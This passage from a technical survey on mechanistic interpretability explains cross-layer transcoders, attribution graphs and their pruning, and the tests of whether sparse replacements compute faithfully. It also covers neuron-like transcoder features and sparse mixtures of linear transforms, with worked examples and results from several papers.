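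A CLT takes more compute per feature, because each feature needs a decoder for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. They found that CLTs still did at least as well as separate transcoders given the same compute, because CLTs need fewer features.

### Making the connections sparse

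Even if only a hundred features are active, each could depend slightly on all the others. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this to computer code, where a function with five arguments is much easier to reason about than one with 32,000. Their method trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and penalises the connections between them. With $d_x$ for the first SAE's decoder, $f$ for the MLP and $e_y$ for the second SAE's encoder, the function from input features to output features is

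$$f_s=e_y\circ f\circ d_x\circ\tau_k$$

The function $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input features. It doesn't change the result, since only $k$ are active anyway, but it makes the derivatives for all inactive features zero and so makes the Jacobian cheap to compute. The loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial f_{s,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|$$

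The first two terms are the usual reconstruction errors (averaged over entries), and the third penalises each derivative of an output feature with respect to an input feature $s_{x,j}$. With $k=32$, up to 1,024 derivatives can be nonzero on one token.

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For the largest, setting $\lambda$ to about 0.5 removed most of the large derivatives and made the model's loss only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. On Pythia-160M, quality fell when $\lambda$ went above 1, almost entirely in the SAE for the output. The features were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. The derivatives were much less sparse in models with random weights, so the sparse connections probably reflect something the model learned.

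A derivative describes only small changes, so the researchers also tested larger ones. They lowered the strength of an active input feature by 1 (the median strength was 2.5) and found that the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. They conclude that the function is mostly linear, but the test doesn't establish that, because it changes only one feature at a time. The function $xy$ would pass perfectly, because for a fixed $y$ it is a straight line in $x$. But the slope of that line is $y$, so the connection differs from input to input. Training also encourages weak connections, so many of the 97.7% may be pairs with almost no connection.

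The method works on one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues haven't yet extended it to the gated MLPs of most recent models.

A stricter approach is to switch connections off completely. If $V_{ji}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, one can multiply it by a learned number $M_{ji}$ that is either 0 or 1 and the same for every input:

$$a_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i M_{ji}V_{ji}\,a_i+b_j\Big)$$

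with $\sigma$ for the transcoder's nonlinear function. Two features are then either connected everywhere or nowhere, and nobody has to choose a cutoff for weak connections. Early trials with cross-layer transcoders on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, showed the expected trade-off, with a lower error when features had more connections. But the error stayed high, and a large share of the features never became active, even in the versions without sparse connections, so these trials say little about whether the idea works. Sparse connections also require the dictionary to divide things up in the way that later features need. A dictionary of combinations, like the one for the coloured shapes, would need many more connections.

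### Building an attribution graph

With a CLT for the whole model, we can swap out every MLP and run the result as a replacement model. Small errors in early layers change what later layers receive, so they accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often their best replacement for the 18-layer model, using only the features, had the same most likely next token as the original. The two matched on 50% of prompts. To leave out trivial cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for all text might be higher.

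To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model in two ways. Like Golden, they freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at every layer and position, which is a constant vector equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's reconstruction. As in *DifFRACT*, the corrected model then matches the original on that prompt by construction.

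The attribution graph for the prompt has a node for each token embedding, each active feature, each error term and each likely output token. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^\top J^{\ell\to t}\,e_t$$

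Here $a_s$ is the feature's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J^{\ell\to t}$ carries that vector to $t$'s layer and position through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Without attention, $J^{\ell\to t}$ is the identity matrix, and the edge is an activation times a sum of dot products, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula. A feature applies its threshold to the sum of all the edges into it.

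A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune. The researchers replace each edge with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If the resulting matrix is $A$, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Suppose the output node has an edge of 3 from feature F and an edge of −1 from an error term. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose F has an edge of 2 from a token embedding and an edge of 2 from another error term, so each has a share of 0.5. The embedding's influence on the output is then 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the error terms account for the remaining 0.625. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that comes from the input tokens entirely through features, here 37.5%. A more lenient measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit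 to nodes whose inputs are partly explained.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The pruned graph for one acronym prompt had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, compared with 236 nodes and 0.87 at a milder setting.

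Sometimes a graph has too many error terms to explain what the model did. Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, for example, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known names suppress them. A graph of its answer about a famous person won't show this suppression unless the researcher already suspects it and adds the missing features by hand.

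### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have inferred the state first, or it might have learned to associate Dallas and capitals directly with Austin.

The researchers labelled the features by looking at text that activates them and grouped those with similar roles. In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate Texas features, and the features for the word "capital" activate a group that favours naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both lead to features that favour the word "Austin". Another route goes directly from Dallas to Austin, so the graph suggests that the model uses the direct route and the route through Texas at the same time.

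They then tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most informative test, the researchers kept the prompt unchanged, suppressed the Texas features, and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain this answer. The result is good evidence that Texas is an intermediate step, and that later layers use whichever state is represented at that step to find the capital.

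The other tests are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because both use the same fixed weights. Only the effects further along the chain are a real test. The interventions are also crude, because they change many features at once and often have to push activations well past zero to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did choose their feature groups and labels before measuring any effects. But they report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

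### Weights that hold for every input

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the weights between features are fixed, and in principle they describe all prompts. For a CLT, the direct weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$V_{s\to t}=\Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

Ameisen and colleagues call these virtual weights because they connect features that may be many layers apart. Most of them are hard to interpret. When the researchers listed the largest weights into a feature that favours naming a game, many came from features with no visible connection to games.

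The cause is interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their vectors overlap whether or not the model uses the overlap. Two features can have a large weight between them that never has any effect because they are never active together. In a sample of 150 million tokens, a sizeable proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active at the same time.

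One remedy is to weight each connection by how often the model uses it:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{s\to t}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{s\to t}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose two features each have a weight of 2 into feature $t$. The first always has activation 3 when $t$ is active, so its TWERA is 6. The second is never active when $t$ is, so its TWERA is 0 and it disappears from the list. With this correction, many more of the connections to the game feature made sense.

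However, a third feature might have a weight of −5 and switch $t$ off whenever it is active. The two features are then never active together, so its TWERA is also 0, although it may be the most important connection. The averages also depend on the text used to compute them. Unlike the fixed weight, TWERA therefore partly reflects which features tend to occur together in that text, and it may not hold for other kinds of text. Neither version includes influence that passes through attention heads.

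Restricting the domain works better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. On this set, they could plot exactly when each feature responds, and most of the weights between features were easy to interpret. Some features respond to one of the two numbers, for example when it ends in 6. These feed "lookup table features", such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which then feed features for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the sum in parallel, and the last layers combine this estimate with the final digit.

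The middle step is there for a mathematical reason. A feature applies its threshold to a sum of contributions, one from each number. Write $u(x)+v(y)$ for that sum, including the offset. Then

$$\big[u(1)+v(4)\big]+\big[u(2)+v(3)\big]=\big[u(1)+v(3)\big]+\big[u(2)+v(4)\big]$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. So a feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and no feature can detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers without an intermediate step. This explains why a circuit has the steps it has, which we couldn't have learned from the graph of a single prompt.

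Interventions on 36 + 59 partly supported the scheme. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers also mislabelled some of these features when they had only ordinary text to go by. They took one for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. In most areas of language, nobody can catch such a mistake by listing every possible input.

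### Other models and other transcoders

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) write in *CLT-Forge* that Anthropic has not released its code for training CLTs. They built an open version and used it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. On Llama, a CLT with 65,536 features per layer took 17 hours to train on eight H100s. The CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness scores around 0.95. These results don't show that the CLTs are better than Anthropic's, because replacement scores depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active features. Training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable and noisy results, so Draye and colleagues kept reconstruction error as the objective.

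*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) applied CLTs to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP's image transformer has one token for each patch of the image and an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. With 128 active features per token at each layer, the CLTs explained 85% to 95% of the variance, depending on the images, the patch size and how the active features were chosen. In one model, the best version explained at least 96% in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

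Replacing the MLPs with CLTs in later layers, or in all layers for the extra token only, did not make CLIP worse at classifying images. In some cases accuracy improved, which shows that the CLTs were computing something different from the original MLPs. Chatzoudis and colleagues used the CLT to measure how much each layer contributes to the final representation, and found that the four largest of the twelve contributions were enough to recover the original accuracy.

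Using the active features more efficiently can also reduce the error. Some layers may need more active features than others on a given token, so *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limits the total across all layers instead of fixing a number for each. With 360 active features per token, the method had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. Dividing the same total among the layers in advance lowered these scores by 0.04 and 0.008, respectively.

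The evidence is mixed on how much the trained features improve on the MLP's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues also made graphs from neurons, leaving out weakly active ones, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) repeated the comparison on 30 prompts with a different way of computing the edges. With between 10 and 100 active units, the transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection, had higher replacement scores than neurons, but transcoders trained with TopK did not. The paper's subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". If that is right, some transcoders add a compute-heavy training step and a reconstruction error to units that were already in the model. The replacement score can't settle whether transcoders are better, because a graph that includes every neuron has no error terms and scores a perfect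 1.0, yet is no easier to understand than the MLP itself.

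## Whether a sparse replacement computes in the same way as the original

A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output, but different procedures can produce the same output, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it arrives at its outputs in the same way as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, says that he underappreciated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's features are clear and add up to the state, its description of the state is valid, even if it is awkward to use. A transcoder can have clear features and a low error on ordinary text and still be wrong about how the layer works. The mistake may show only on unusual inputs, where the two procedures give different answers.

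A single-layer transcoder has to match the layer's true output after only one nonlinear step, which limits how differently it can compute that output. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But Olah's experiment shows that a transcoder can still go wrong in one step.

### A memorised data point

The layer in the experiment computes absolute values, using the pair of ReLU neurons from earlier for each coordinate:

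$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

We therefore know which features a faithful transcoder should have. In most training inputs, each coordinate has a fixed probability of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on these inputs alone learns almost exactly the layer's neurons.

Olah then added one special input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, which recurs in a fixed share of the training data. The layer treats $p$ like any other input. But when $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature whose contribution to the output is

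$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

This "datapoint feature" responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates also changed direction, so they no longer responded to $p$.

A simplified version shows why training favours this. The input has three coordinates, all zero or positive, so the layer returns it unchanged. The faithful transcoder has one feature for each coordinate, ReLU($x_i$). The memorising transcoder has a datapoint feature, ReLU($x_1+x_2+x_3-2$), which adds (1, 1, 1) to the output, and three altered features, such as ReLU($x_1-x_2-x_3$), which adds only to the first coordinate.

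| Input | Correct output | Active features, faithful | Output, memorising | Active features, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If inputs like (1, 1, 0) are rare, the memorising transcoder has almost no error and uses fewer features. Memorisation requires both repetition and the sparsity penalty. The penalty favours replacing three active features with one, and repetition makes that reduction frequent enough to matter. When Olah varied both, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

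Datapoint features aren't always a mistake. Language models probably memorise some text, and a faithful transcoder should have features for that text. But the transcoder alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the derivatives

In the simplified example, the two transcoders give the same output at $p$ but respond differently to small changes there. Raising $x_1$ slightly should raise only the first output. In the memorising transcoder it raises all three, because the datapoint feature depends on their sum. The Jacobians at $p$ are

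$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposal is to add the squared difference between the Jacobians, summed over all entries, to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x)-J_{\mathrm{TC}}(x)\rVert_F^2$$

Here the output error is zero, but the penalty is 6, because six entries differ by 1.

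The Jacobian is a sensible thing to match because of how it depends on the weights. In a ReLU layer it is a sum over the active neurons:

$$J(x)=\sum_{u\ \text{active}}w_u^{\mathrm{out}}\big(w_u^{\mathrm{in}}\big)^\top$$

We can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing how the layer works. These changes alter the weights but not the Jacobian. Jacobians computed at many inputs also reflect which neurons are active together.

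For a real MLP, each Jacobian has millions of entries, so calculating the whole matrix at every training step would be extremely expensive. A random vector gives a cheap estimate. Let $D$ be the difference between the two Jacobians, and let each entry of $v$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Dv\rVert^2=\sum_{j,k}(D^\top D)_{jk}\,\mathbb E[v_jv_k]=\sum_j(D^\top D)_{jj}=\lVert D\rVert_F^2$$

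The middle step works because $\mathbb E[v_jv_k]$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, $\lVert Dv\rVert^2$ is 12 for the two vectors whose signs all agree and 4 for the other six, so the average is 6, as expected. Training can therefore use $\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v-J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\rVert^2$ with a fresh random vector each time, without computing the full matrices. This is Hutchinson's estimator, which *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (2025) also uses to control how much a decoder stretches space.

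The penalty mostly fixed Olah's transcoder, which no longer learned the datapoint feature. Its features for the three coordinates of $p$ were still slightly rotated.

Olah has two reservations about the method. The first is that a transcoder could keep an ordinary sparsity penalty low by using features that are barely active but have large derivatives. A feature can behave this way if it has very large input weights and a very negative offset. For instance, ReLU($100x-99.9$) is only 0.1 at $x=1$, but its slope there is 100. Olah used a tanh penalty, like the one for cross-layer transcoders, which makes such features less advantageous.

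The second reservation is that a perfect match may be undesirable. If an MLP in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature when it is active, and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce these unwanted small values too, so Olah wants a closer match but not a perfect one. He asks readers to treat these ideas with low confidence, like early results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

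Matching Jacobians tests whether the replacement responds to small changes as the original does, so even a perfect match can't distinguish between two mechanisms that respond identically. For example, a skip transcoder can match a ReLU neuron with a feature for positive inputs or with one for negative inputs, and both versions have the correct slope everywhere.

### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also leave out steps of the computation, as the Copenhagen example suggested. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to test this. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

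$$\begin{aligned}e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),& f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),& h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)\end{aligned}$$

and the second layer computes ReLU($e+f+g+h-1$), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, it used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table, and four of them responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final answer directly. Judging by the CLT, the second layer doesn't use the first layer's results, but cutting that connection in the real network breaks the network.

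The sparsity penalty encourages a single feature to have several decoder vectors, because adding a vector to an active feature increases the penalty less than activating a separate feature with that vector. Two decoder vectors of length 1 add about 1.41 to the penalty if they belong to the same feature, but 2 if they belong to separate features.

The evidence from real models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, CLTs often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders for single layers had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers. Both results are what we would expect if CLTs skip steps. Readers of the post disagreed about what counts as a failure, and one argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong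 predictions on new inputs. The circuit in Lange and colleagues' example leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention, which is enough to disqualify it as an explanation of the update.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

We don't have a list of the correct features for a real MLP, but we do have the neurons it uses to compute its output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 open transcoders for close copies of single neurons among their features.

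They first had to give each neuron a single input direction, which is not obvious in a gated MLP, where each neuron has two input vectors. Its activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, with $g=w^{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w^{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x$. (Some models use a similar function in place of SiLU.) When $g$ is large, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is about $gu$ and increases fastest along

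$$u\,w^{\mathrm{gate}}+g\,w^{\mathrm{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ have about the same size, this direction is $w^{\mathrm{up}}+w^{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and $w^{\mathrm{up}}-w^{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

A "neuron feature" is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single unit. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B, whose states have 2,560 numbers, typically have a similarity of around 0.02.

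Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. The table gives their share of all active features for some transcoders.

| Model | First half of layers, cutoff 0.7 | Second half of layers, cutoff 0.7 | Two thirds of the way through, cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 63.8% |
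| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% | 64.9% |

The increase with depth appears in 11 of the 13 transcoders. The paper's summary that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers is less secure, since it holds for seven of the 13 at the stricter cutoff. The effect of model size also depends on the measure. In the Gemma 3 family, the share rises steadily with size in the last column but not in the one before it. The number of neuron features in the dictionary does grow with model size. The researchers explain this by saying that larger models have more neurons to copy, since the dictionaries all have the same width.

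If copies of neurons are the reliable part of a transcoder, they should reappear when it is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights, and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other. With 32,000 TopK features, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, and roughly half were copies of neurons. The layer has 20,480 units if each neuron counts as two, so the million-feature transcoder found few stable features beyond that number.

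This result doesn't carry over to JumpReLU transcoders, the type in the Gemma rows of the table. Of 262,000 features, 67,000 reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features were something else. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't explained these. Part of the instability in TopK transcoders may come from the training method, since many of their other features stayed close to their random starting directions. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness. A feature might reappear because it reflects a pattern in the text that the layer doesn't use.

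Comparing Jacobians tests faithfulness more directly. In layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, each treated as one long vector, had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. The neuron features' agreement with the MLP is unsurprising, because a copied neuron contributes nearly the same term to the Jacobian as the original. The low score for the other features is more informative, because a feature that isn't a copy could still have represented what several neurons do together. However, the comparison covers only small changes to the input, and Olah's argument about superposition suggests that a good transcoder need not reproduce everything in the Jacobian.

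Shabalin and Piotrowski have a preliminary result that supports Lange and colleagues. In two open CLTs, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least like neurons.

### Reconstruction and replacement

The error of a transcoder can mean two things. Reconstruction error measures how far its output $\hat y$ is from the MLP's output $y$. It is usually expressed as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus the explained variance. Replacement error measures how much the model's predictions change when the transcoders take over. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

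$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $w$, and $Q(w)$ is the probability after the replacement. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The two measures can rank replacements in opposite orders. Suppose an MLP outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A replacement that outputs (10, −1) has a squared error of 4, about 4% of the output's squared length, but it flips the sign of the number that later layers use. A replacement that outputs (0, 1) has a squared error of 100, about 99% of the squared length, but it leaves the prediction unchanged.

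Shabalin and Piotrowski made a rival to the transcoder from the model's own neurons by keeping the $k$ strongest activations and setting the others to zero. Without any adjustment this worked badly. On Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

$$\hat y=W\,y_{\text{top-}k}+b$$

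The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the unexplained variance stayed substantially higher than theirs. Further corrections, including a direct linear path from the layer's input, reduced the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison between neurons and transcoders was uneven. The correction was trained to reduce the KL divergence as well as the reconstruction error, and the published transcoders received no such correction. A fair test would give both the same extra training. The correction also changes what the neurons do, because multiplying the output by $W$ keeps each neuron's original activation but amounts to giving it a new vector to add to the residual stream.

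The type of training can matter as much as the type of unit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse adapters to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning on a model's MLPs. Removing one term from the training loss left the reconstruction error low but substantially raised the KL divergence in tests that replaced only some of the layers.

### Circuits made of neurons

A replacement model has to work on all text, but to explain one behaviour, it may be enough to find the neurons that matter for it and leave the rest of the model intact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do".

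They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, and each coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The remaining gap between neurons and SAE features closed when the researchers changed how they scored importance. Their method, RelP, freezes normalisation, attention weights and the factor $\sigma$ in SiLU, much as Golden does. It splits the credit for a gated neuron's product equally between the gate and the other factor. If the product is 5.285, each receives about 2.64. This avoids giving all the credit to one factor, though the equal split is only a convention.

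With this method, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the agreement behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features needed about as many units and also leave a reconstruction error, which circuits of neurons do not have.

The circuits are much less compact if we also count connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80% of the behaviour. That is too many for anyone to follow, although a person could read descriptions of 200 neurons. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

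The researchers repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Tracing found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing any other group except the one for "state" also changed the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable roles in the computation, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is understandable, because the 23 neurons were selected by hand.

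Shabalin and Piotrowski's paper partly follows up this work, and one of its case studies shows how hard it can be to dismiss features that don't closely match neurons. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 related transcoder features, 63 of which closely matched neurons. Removing the contributions of those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers call them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone, like the backup heads in the indirect object circuit.

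### What transcoders find that neurons miss

The strongest argument for transcoders has always been that their features are easier to understand. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE features scored much better than neurons on automated interpretability tests, even when the tests used only the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the advantage over neurons depends on how active the neurons are. When shown only the strongest examples, a language model could distinguish neurons about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activation, it did noticeably worse on neurons, because they respond to more unrelated things at lower activations.

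Transcoders also have a clear advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. The researchers tested 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they chose the single unit that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and for none with neurons. The advantage depends heavily on the transcoder, since two versions for Qwen 3 4B scored only 21.7% and 2.6%. On 113 broader classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders in all eight models.

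Transcoders may be most useful in early layers. In attribution graphs for nine transcoders, neuron features made up at most a third of the features in the early layers, and a smaller share of the most influential ones. These layers may do more of their computation in superposition, which would leave more for a transcoder to separate.

Even in later layers, a transcoder can make a group of neurons easier to understand. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples all contained the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with one feature's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder therefore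 collects a concept spread over several neurons into one unit, but it is unclear whether the model itself uses that combination as a unit.

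## Explaining an update as a transformation of a shape

A dictionary of features can describe a layer accurately without showing the rule the layer follows. For example, each lookup table feature that Ameisen and colleagues found for addition covers a single pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9. Covering every pair takes 100 entries, and a reader would have to notice without help that all 100 are cases of addition.

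Suppose instead that the network places the ten digits around a circle, with the digit $d$ at $36d$ degrees. To add 7 and 5, we add their angles, 252 and 180 degrees. The total is 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Adding angles this way gives the right last digit for all 100 pairs of digits.

Adding an angle $\alpha$ to a point at angle $\beta$ is a rotation, which is a linear map:

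$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\alpha+\beta)\\ \sin(\alpha+\beta)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha&-\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha&\cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\beta\\ \sin\beta\end{pmatrix}$$

In this kind of explanation, $p$ and $q$ give positions on a shape, and $g$ is a geometric transformation such as a rotation. If the first digit is 7, for example, one matrix gives the right answer for every second digit, so ten matrices, one for each first digit, can replace the 100 entries. Expanding the formula gives only four products, each multiplying a coordinate of one digit by a coordinate of the other, and gated MLP neurons can compute products.

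### Replacing features with small matrices

In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed replacing an MLP with a large set of matrices, of which only a few are active on any token. The method, developed at Anthropic, is called MOLT for short. Its formula is

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi\big(e_t\cdot x-b_t\big)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

The factor with $\phi$ is a gate. It is zero for most transforms on a given token, and otherwise it sets the transform's strength. An active transcoder feature always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, whereas the output of an active transform also depends on the rest of the state. For the digits, one transform could have a gate that opens when the first digit is 7 and a matrix that rotates the second digit by 252 degrees.

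The matrix $V_t$ reduces the state to a few numbers, and $U_t$ turns those numbers into an output vector. The number of these values limits the transform's rank, the number of independent directions it can respond to. For Haiku, the best results came from a mixture of ranks. For every transform of rank 512 there were two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each group had the same total number of weights. Training penalises each active transform by its gate value times the size of its matrix.

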